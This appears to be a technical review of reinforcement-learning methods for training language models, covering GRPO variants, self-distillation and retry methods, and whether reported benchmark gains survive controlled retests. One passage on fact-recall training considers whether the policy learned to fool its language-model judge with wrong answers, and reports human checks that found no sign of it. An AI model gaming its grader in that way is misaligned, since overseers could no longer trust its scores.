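The usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2 caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 1.2, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the update, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, which helps the policy keep its answers varied. The change added two points on AIME.

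Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested the weights with RAFT, a simple method that samples several answers and trains the policy only on the correct ones. Adding the weights and clipping raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mathematics tests from 52.3% to 56.1%. Adding the weights without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT. Clipping may affect only a few tokens, as Ahmadian and colleagues found, but Xiong and colleagues suspect that those few can destabilise training.

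Whether training on older rollouts saves time depends on the length of the run. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with either four updates or one per batch of rollouts, on science questions and a tool-use task. After an hour, Qwen3-8B averaged 61% with four updates and 62% with one. After five hours, it averaged 70% with four and 63% with one. Olmo3-7B showed the same pattern. The researchers chose each version's settings by its five-hour results, which may explain why the four-update version started slowly.

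### Retrying from the point of failure

In tasks with many steps, most of a failed attempt may be fine. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses the good part. With a budget of eight rollouts per task, the policy makes four attempts from the beginning. It then reviews each one and finds the turn where any problem first appeared. If the attempt was not fully successful, the policy retries from that turn with its own advice in the prompt. If a ten-turn attempt went wrong at turn seven, the retry needs only four new turns.

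For training, R3L joins the retry to the original first six turns and deletes the advice, so that the policy learns to act well without it. The update skips the six turns that both attempts share, since they can't be the reason one did better. This avoids a weakness of GRPO, which penalises every step of a failed rollout, including the good ones. R3L also triples the advantages of above-average rollouts and fixes the advantage of the best rollout in each group at 3. Otherwise, the policy would mostly learn what to avoid on hard tasks, where many rollouts fail.

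Shi and colleagues tested R3L with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the smallest model's success rate rose from 72.0% with GRPO to 92.8% with R3L. The 7-billion-parameter model improved much less, from 93.3% to 94.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, all three models gained about five points. R3L used the same number of rollouts as GRPO, and the retries reduced the number of turns per update by 28–34% on tasks with several steps. However, the policy also has to write the reviews and do extra supervised training to remain good at reviewing and retrying. Generating rollouts still took less time than with GRPO in the four settings where the researchers measured it.

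Most of the large gain on ALFWorld came from changes other than retrying. Without reviews and retries, the smallest model still reached 89.4%, so the other changes account for about five sixths of its improvement over GRPO. They include tripling the advantages and removing the importance weights and the KL penalty. GRPO was also unstable on this task, with the policy drifting very far from its starting point. On WebShop and GSM8K, retrying accounts for most of the gain.

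The method also depends on how well the policy finds its own mistakes. With the seven-billion-parameter model, 74% of retries beat the original attempt on ALFWorld, but only 27% did on competition mathematics. The smallest model needed a warm-up period before its reviews became useful.

### A signal for every token

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, while distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities, can give each token its own. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a rollout and the teacher computes, at every position, its own probability for each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A rollout of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such comparisons instead of a single score.

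This should save many rollouts, and the teacher uses fairly little compute because it only reads the student's answers. But the method requires a better model to act as the teacher, and Hübotter and colleagues point out that a lab trying to surpass the best existing models doesn't have one.

Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses the policy as its own teacher. After an attempt, the policy reads it again, this time with feedback $f$ in the prompt, such as an error message or a correct answer from the same group. The feedback changes the probabilities it gives to the tokens it already wrote. Training then minimises

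$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

while holding the second distribution fixed. The policy thus learns to give, without feedback, the probabilities it would have given with it. In effect, each possible token $v$ gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v|x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If this feedback lowers the probability of the "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, while the advantages of tokens that the feedback doesn't affect stay close to zero. GRPO would have penalized every token in the function equally.

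SDPO can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails, if the failures come with informative error messages. On recent competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. The researchers ran each method with three seeds. When applied to one very hard programming problem at a time, SDPO also found solutions with a third as many attempts as ordinary repeated sampling.

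The results were less consistent when the only feedback was whether an answer was right. In that case, SDPO used successful attempts to correct failed ones on the same question, so it needed at least one success. Across the science and tool-use tasks, it averaged 70.2% after five hours, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. But it scored higher in only seven of the ten comparisons, and chemistry accounts for about nine tenths of its average lead. On biology, GRPO did better with both models.

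SDPO adds little compute time, because the second pass over a rollout takes far less time than generating it. Its main limitation is that the policy must be able to interpret the feedback. The gains grew with model size, which suggests that a weak model gives itself poor training targets. Like earlier methods that train a policy on criticism, SDPO would be vulnerable to mistaken feedback.

### Which parts of GRPO are necessary?

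Several of these methods remove parts of GRPO without apparent harm. Xiong and colleagues tested the parts more systematically by comparing GRPO with simpler algorithms. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, and each algorithm's settings were tuned separately.

| Algorithm | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT with importance weights and clipping | Correct answers | 56.1% | 27.6% |
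| REINFORCE without a baseline | All answers | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Mixed groups | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE on mixed groups only | Mixed groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

REINFORCE did much better when it ignored groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, and almost all of the improvement came from dropping the all-wrong groups. This version of REINFORCE gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 and has no baseline, so a group of four wrong answers pushes the policy away from all four without pushing it toward a better one. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels this effect, so the group wastes rollouts but does no direct harm. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering is GRPO's main advantage and that dividing by the standard deviation adds little.

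One of their own results does not fit this conclusion. REINFORCE with the group's mean reward subtracted did no better than plain REINFORCE, even though it cancels uniform groups just as GRPO does. GRPO differs from that version mainly in dividing by the standard deviation. The division may therefore matter more when combined with the subtraction, though chance or differences in settings could also explain the result.

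In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) ask whether GRPO needs importance weights and clipping. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems. A version without either feature beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in eight, so the result is better evidence that the features are unnecessary than that removing them helps.

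This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that clipping is important. When every update uses fresh rollouts, the importance weights all equal 1 and there is nothing to clip. Importance weights and clipping matter only when a lab makes several updates on the same batch to save time.

The two papers disagree about how much learning from wrong answers helps. With Xiong and colleagues' larger models, RAFT, which learns only from correct answers, came close to GRPO. With Carrino and colleagues' smallest model, RAFT caused the answers to collapse to a minimal length within 20 updates, and the average score on English mathematics tests fell from 19.8% to 8.7%. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model did not collapse and scored 36.0% with RAFT, slightly below the 37.3% it scored with GRPO. A small model produces few correct answers to learn from, which probably explains much of the difference.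 Even in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first but fell behind after its answers lost variety. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to help a policy keep exploring.

Carrino and colleagues also found that the group baseline is essential. Without it, training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 32.8% to 30.9%.

### From mathematics to alignment

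These experiments used mathematics, science questions, programming, tool use and simulated environments, where a program can check success. None trained a policy to be honest, to refuse harmful requests appropriately or to satisfy human preferences. Shi and colleagues note that they have not tested R3L on tasks with subjective criteria, such as creative writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which aims to extend RL with verifiable rewards to writing, calls dynamic sampling DAPO's key improvement, but dynamic sampling as DAPO defines it needs answers that are clearly right or wrong.

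A reward model gives graded scores, so the answers in a group almost never all score the same. GRPO can then exaggerate trivial differences. If four answers score 5.01 and four score 4.99, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 7 and 3. When the small differences are only noise in the reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. Dr. GRPO's removal of this division could therefore matter more for training on preferences than on mathematics.

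Rare failures are the opposite problem. Suppose a policy handles a type of harmful request correctly 99.9% of the time, and a judge marks each answer as acceptable or not. Only 0.8% of groups of eight would contain both acceptable and unacceptable answers, so dynamic sampling would need about 1,000 rollouts to find each useful group. Methods that learn from written feedback could get more out of each failure, but the policy would still have to produce one first.

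## Do the reported gains survive controlled tests?

Some gains hold up, but many shrink when other researchers repeat the measurement. Liu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter Oat-Zero model, trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems). Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the same model ten times and got an average of 28.0% (between eight and nine problems). The original score came from a single run in which the model always chose its most probable token. In the re-test, Oat-Zero still beat the model it was trained from, which averaged 20.7%, but by much less than the published score suggests.

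### Luck and test settings

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. In a test, it determines which token the model picks when several are likely. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each, changing nothing else, and scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME, which has 30 problems, and 2.5 on AMC, which has 40. The one- and two-point gains that Yu and colleagues attribute to parts of DAPO are each smaller than one AIME problem, so only an average over many attempts could detect them.

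Many RL projects start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that learned from the written reasoning of a much larger one. On AIME 2024, it averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between random seeds. If a lab tested it twice with different seeds, the second score would be at least 5 points higher than the first about 23% of the time. A lab that tests once before training and once after could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement from training.

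Other test settings matter about as much. Changing the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running one small model on five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one common testing program and 17.7% with another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models in a single set-up, using the best temperature for each model. They ran ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table shows results for four models that other groups trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with standard deviations across seeds.

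| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 | 84.9% ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 | 85.1% ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 | 86.6% ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 | 87.9% ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 | 87.8% ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but none of its three models did significantly better than the starting model. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, only DeepScaleR improved robustly. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but 4.7 on AIME 2025, a difference they take as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

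The re-test's conclusion is probably too harsh on some of the methods. Its main chart compares each method's average with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error, and FastCuRL's lead is 3.7 times, so luck with seeds is unlikely to explain either. However, rerunning a model with new seeds doesn't show how it would do on 30 different problems, and STILL-3's lead on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points. The re-test also covered just one trained model per method, and training again with the same method could give a better or worse model.

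RL helped more when it started from a base model, which has only had pre-training. RL training by three groups raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but the developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, trained with RL from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, scored higher than the corresponding instruction-tuned model on MATH-500 (83.9% against 77.1%) and AIME 2025 (15.7% against 7.3%). Hochlehnert and colleagues say it outperformed that model on every benchmark, but in their own results it scored lower on Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%).

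Supervised fine-tuning gave the most consistent improvements. OpenThinker, a fine-tuned version of the same instruction-tuned Qwen model, reached 26.0% on AIME 2025. But it learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, while the RL models found their own solutions. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a strong teacher than for supervised fine-tuning being a better algorithm.

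### Starting scores that are too low

A gain also looks too large if the starting score is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers. They compared each starting model's reported score with results from its developer or from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu had also worked on. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than these sources did, and in several cases the trained model scored below the higher score found elsewhere for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues suspect causes that a developer can fix without training the model, such as unsuitable sampling temperatures, tight limits on answer length and graders that could not find the answer in the text.

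One of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that RL on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 51.7%. If that is the right baseline, the gain falls from 37.6 points to 21.9.

The corrected gain isn't reliable either, because it is the difference between scores from two different set-ups. A set-up that adds 15 points to the starting model's score might also raise the trained model's score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the analysis by Chandak and colleagues as an attempted replication, but it compared published scores and involved no new runs. The analysis shows that the papers' evidence is weak, but it doesn't establish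 how well the methods work.

The problem also occurs outside RL. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed to solve differential equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods performed.

A lab can also compare its RL-trained model with the wrong baseline. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. They initially measured the gains from RL against a checkpoint, or saved copy, from an earlier stage of fine-tuning than the one RL started from.

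| Test | Gain over the wrong checkpoint | Gain over the right checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +40.00 | +1.46 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.78 | +9.47 |
| CrossSum (summarizing across languages) | −10.87 | +5.81 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | +2.26 | −0.12 |

The final model scored 74.38% on AIME 2025, but the gain from RL was first measured against the wrong checkpoint, which had scored 34.38%. The right checkpoint scored 72.92%, so supervised fine-tuning had produced almost all of the apparent gain before RL began. The error also made RL seem to have harmed summarizing when it had improved it. Raj and colleagues found the mistake in the record of which model file the test had loaded. Checking the baseline scores had not revealed it, since nearly all of them matched.

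Even with the right checkpoint, a gain can mean less than it seems. The model's score on MATH rose by about 35 points during RL. The grader looks for a final answer in a box, and the share of answers with a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%. Among boxed answers, accuracy barely changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%. The extra boxes therefore account for about 33 of the 35 points:

$$(0.916 - 0.552) \times 91.1 \approx 33$$

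Some of the unboxed answers may have been correct. Raj and colleagues have not regraded them, so nobody knows how much the model improved at mathematics. They also trained each main version with only one seed.

### Gains from random rewards

Even a gain over a correctly measured baseline doesn't show that the model learned from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

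| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewards that ignored correctness also improved other Qwen2.5 models, though random rewards did so less reliably. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse with wrong or random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' one-example training on these models, along with a method that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer. With few exceptions, both methods helped only Qwen models.

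Qwen2.5-Math's existing use of Python code explains part of the gain. Before training, 65% of its answers contained reasoning written as Python code, even though the model could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, while other answers were right 28.0% of the time. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That accounts for about 8 of the 21 points, so the answers must also have improved in other ways, perhaps in their formatting.

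Random rewards can change a model's behaviour in a consistent direction. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace this effect to clipping. With the usual limits, a token's probability can rise from 0.9 to 1 but fall only to 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, so over many updates these unequal limits tend to make the token more likely, which strengthens habits that are already strong.

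Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two actions that are equally good on average. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy already preferred. A surprising result with GRPO may therefore be due to the algorithm rather than to language models.

Chandak and colleagues included *Spurious Rewards* among their seven papers because of its starting score of 49.4%. If the starting score is instead 64.3%, the figure Hochlehnert and colleagues give, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. Random rewards would then produce less than half as much gain as correct rewards, instead of almost three quarters as much.

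The Spurious Rewards team replied in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that their results hold across several prompts. They also reported that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4%. If this means percentage points, the model reached about 69%, close to its 71% after training on random rewards. This supports the critics' point that changing the prompt can produce much of the gain seen from training. But the two sides mostly agree, since the Spurious Rewards paper advises researchers to test new methods on several families of models. Its revised abstract says that large gains on Qwen need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

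Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models tested. Other rewards changed the AIME 2025 score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5 may have seen some of the older problems during pre-training, which would make it easier for almost any reward to bring out the answers.

Wang and colleagues' one-example study reports a similarly odd finding. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 27.4% on MATH-500 without any reward for its answers, after training that only encouraged varied token choices. Tianle Wang investigates this finding in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, links such contradictory findings to how well the model already fits the task.

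This especially affects claims about sample efficiency. If almost any update improves Qwen's math scores, a method that uses one example or noisy labels will seem very efficient, although the example or labels may contribute little. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than gains over the starting model, because a low starting score inflates every method's gain equally. Results from two model families are more reliable still. For example, Xiong and colleagues found with both Qwen and Llama that GRPO does no better than REINFORCE on mixed groups.

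### Comparing algorithms on equal terms

Methods are hard to compare because each new algorithm usually comes with its own data, model and tests. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built OXRL, a common system that changes only the algorithm and the parts that algorithm needs. The study used about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. It took roughly 235 GPU-hours, which Li prices at about $700, so controlled tests at this scale are cheap.

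All the models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the table gives their accuracy on its test problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the correct solutions, while DPO and its variants used pairs of the models' own answers. SimPO, one of these variants, drops DPO's reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, is the only online method in the table.

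| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

Among the offline methods, SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last. A lab that chose among these methods by testing them on small models would have picked the wrong one for the larger model. Online RL was the best method overall at 1.5 billion, 3.6 points ahead of SFT and 8.9 ahead of DPO, but it took about six times as long as SFT. Li did not test it on the larger models.

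Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, running each five times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one of the 19 would seem to differ from DPO by chance even if all were equally good. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

None of the variants beat DPO by this standard, and only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points worse. ORPO did best, averaging 53.9% to DPO's 49.8%. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good, was 0.013. That is below the usual threshold, so a paper that tested only ORPO could have reported a significant improvement.

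The differences between algorithms almost disappeared on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of the five main methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. On the harder problems of MATH, all five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, their average scores differed by at most 0.47 points, and no method scored more than 0.3 points above or below the untrained model.

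### Weak points of the OXRL study

The OXRL study needs the same scrutiny as the work it tests. It has a single author, covers one family of models, and trains them only on school mathematics. Li did not use human preference data, for which many of the DPO variants were designed, and acknowledges that such data might produce a different ranking.

Formatting distorts the results for the larger models. Li's main scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% by this rule, but 62.9% when the grader accepted correct numbers in other formats, so the main results for that model mostly measure formatting. Li attributes a 68-point gain for DPO to the increase from 3 to 7 billion parameters, but most of that gain probably comes from better formatting.

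The reversal at 7 billion parameters is also mostly due to format. With the more flexible grading, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and SFT's rises by 3.9 to about 80.3%. This shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6, which is too small to be meaningful on a test of 1,319 problems. All the runs at this size used LoRA, while the runs in the table for smaller models trained every parameter. LoRA made little difference in a separate check at 3 billion, though the format failure makes that check hard to interpret.

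SimPO's poor results with smaller models may come from its settings. Li multiplies the average log-probabilities by 0.1 and sets a margin of 0.5 between the better answer and the worse one. Meeting that margin requires the better answer's tokens to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the worse answer's. The loss therefore keeps pushing hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Li used default settings for the DPO variants rather than tuning each one, so a poor score could reflect either the method or its settings.

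The same doubt applies more strongly to CISPO, another relative of GRPO. The smallest model scored 0.15% after CISPO training, down from 19.6% before training. Clipping affected 73–85% of tokens, and the KL value was "not a number", which usually means that a calculation has failed. Other labs have used CISPO to train large models, so the problem is more likely to be in the set-up than in the method.

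The finding that no variant beats DPO is also weaker than it sounds. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so with five runs each, even a variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. The test could rule out a very large improvement but could easily miss one of 3 or 4 points, so it doesn't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss function is worth only about 1 point.

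A software bug makes it uncertain how much scores vary between runs. Li found that the system gave most algorithms the training data in the same order whatever the seed, so runs meant to be separate were identical. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Yet Li reports scores that differ between runs for every variant, which is hard to reconcile with identical training and a test without randomness. After fixing the bug, Li trained plain DPO three more times, and the standard deviation was only 0.6 points. If that figure is right, ORPO's lead would exceed even the corrected threshold, and the conclusion that no variant beats DPO would be wrong.

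None of the models trained on MATH problems, which is a simpler explanation for the narrow spread on MATH than Li's. Li's explanation is that the choice of algorithm matters mainly for getting the format right, but at 1.5 billion parameters, strict and flexible grading of GSM8K agreed to within 1.4 points, so formatting in that sense can't produce a spread of 19 points. The results show that brief training on easy problems barely transfers to hard ones, whatever the algorithm, but they don't show whether the algorithms would differ if a lab trained on hard problems. Each score also has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH is meaningless.

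The study's more reliable lessons are about method. Rankings from one model size and one test may not hold for others, and a few runs with properly separate seeds can reveal errors that don't show up in a single run.

### A gain that held across models

Some recent evidence for RL meets most of these standards. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL helps a model recall facts it learned in pre-training. They repeated their own experiment under varied conditions, though they did not replicate an earlier method. The models had to answer trivia questions without reasoning first and were rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions, so that memorized answers would not count as progress.

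On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, all three families of models improved.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| PPO | 46.4% | 37.1% | 32.5% |

Llama gained more than Qwen, so this is not another effect peculiar to Qwen. Larger models also improved, including a 72-billion-parameter Qwen that rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one set of questions usually helped on others, but RL made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a much harder set on which the models started at around 4–5%.

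One possible weakness is that the same language model judge graded the answers in both training and testing, so the policy could have learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. Yang and colleagues compared 200 of the judge's decisions with human ones. People agreed with 92% of them, and the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected. Agreement was higher after RL than before it, whereas it would have fallen if the policy had learned to fool the judge.

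RL mostly made it easier for the model to retrieve facts it already knew. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 attempts, the model could usually find the same facts without RL. DeepScaleR shows a similar pattern in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. On AIME 2024, it beat its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough.

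Yang and colleagues found that training on only the hardest questions gave about 83% of the full improvement. These were the questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, about 18% of the total. Training on them worked because the policy occasionally found a right answer, which RL then reinforced. This suggests that a lab could get most of the benefit from far fewer questions with known answers. However, finding those questions by the same method would take 128 attempts at every candidate, so the lab would need many more rollouts to save on labelled questions.

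## Do methods work when another lab adopts them?

Some methods work in other labs, but labs rarely adopt a method unchanged, and settings that work in one lab's system can fail in another's. Adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because a lab may choose a method for convenience. But labs train larger models for longer than most researchers running controlled tests can afford, which can reveal problems that small experiments miss.

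### GRPO at Qwen and MiniMax

DeepSeek's GRPO became the usual starting point, and most adopters modified it. ByteDance's DAPO raised the upper clipping limit and replaced uninformative prompts. In the Meta-led study *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from a version of GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty. Two other labs found that GRPO failed on their models, for different reasons.

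At Alibaba, the problem was with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a single update to a 48-layer Qwen model changed about 10% of the experts that processed a given rollout. A small update could therefore sharply change a token's probability, and GRPO's importance weights fluctuated so much that training did not converge. The Qwen team first solved this with Routing Replay, which records the experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use the same ones when calculating the weights. Training then converged, but Routing Replay needed extra memory and communication between processors.

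MiniMax, another Chinese company, attributed its problems with GRPO to clipping, which excludes a token in a good answer from further updates on a batch once its probability has risen by more than a set limit. MiniMax made 16 updates on each batch of rollouts. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), clipping affected words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning. The base model rarely used these words, and they tended to pass the limit after the first update, so they contributed nothing to the later ones. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, did not help enough.

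### CISPO

MiniMax's replacement, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization), limits the importance weight $\rho_t$ but never drops a token. With a cap of $c$, each token contributes

$$\min(\rho_t,\,c)\;A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

If a token in a good answer has become six times as likely since the policy generated the rollout, GRPO gives it no weight in the update. CISPO with a cap of 4 gives it four times the weight of a token whose probability has not changed. In MiniMax's own test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 with half as many updates.

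Several groups have since used CISPO, and their versions differ. Khatri and colleagues chose it for their recipe, ScaleRL. Thinking Machines Lab offers it in Tinker, its model-training service. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used Tinker to train small add-ons for a large model. *RLAX* (2025) describes a training system for TPUs, Google's AI chips, and includes CISPO as one setting of a general formula.

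| Version | Limits on the importance weight | What divides the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | Upper limit only | Standard deviation of the group's rewards |
| ScaleRL | Upper limit only (4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well) | Standard deviation of all advantages in the batch |
| Tinker | 0 to 4 | Nothing |
| RLAX | Upper and lower limits | Standard deviation of the group's rewards |

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports a clipping setting of 0.01. If it uses MiniMax's formula, which adds the setting to 1, the largest possible weight is only 1.01. MiniMax has also changed its own version of CISPO. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) applies it to single steps of an agent's work, so that the software can shorten or rewrite the conversation history between steps.

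CISPO evidently still works with these changes, but not all of its adopters tested it independently. *Reuse your FLOPs*, for example, uses it because Khatri and colleagues did. The best outside evidence for CISPO comes from Khatri and colleagues, who compared it with DAPO and with GSPO, Qwen's alternative.

### GSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole answer, their geometric mean:

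$$s = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\rho_t\right)$$

If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer become twice as likely and ten others half as likely, the changes cancel and $s$ is 1. If only the ten increases occur, $s$ is $2^{0.01}$, or about 1.007. Averaging keeps $s$ so close to 1 that the clipping limits have to be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. With these limits, GSPO leaves the whole of a good answer with $s$ = 1.007 out of the update.

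In the Qwen team's experiment, a 30-billion-parameter MoE model learned more from the same compute with GSPO than with GRPO and Routing Replay, even though GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The team then used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

Other labs have had mixed results with GSPO. Khatri and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as CISPO on a dense model, but only with clipping limits about ten times as wide as Qwen's. Some of their GSPO runs also collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the smaller model but not Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model, and they found no bug that would explain the problem. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also reports that GSPO failed to converge consistently on a large MoE model. However, that version of GSPO included a value model and was being compared with the report's own method.

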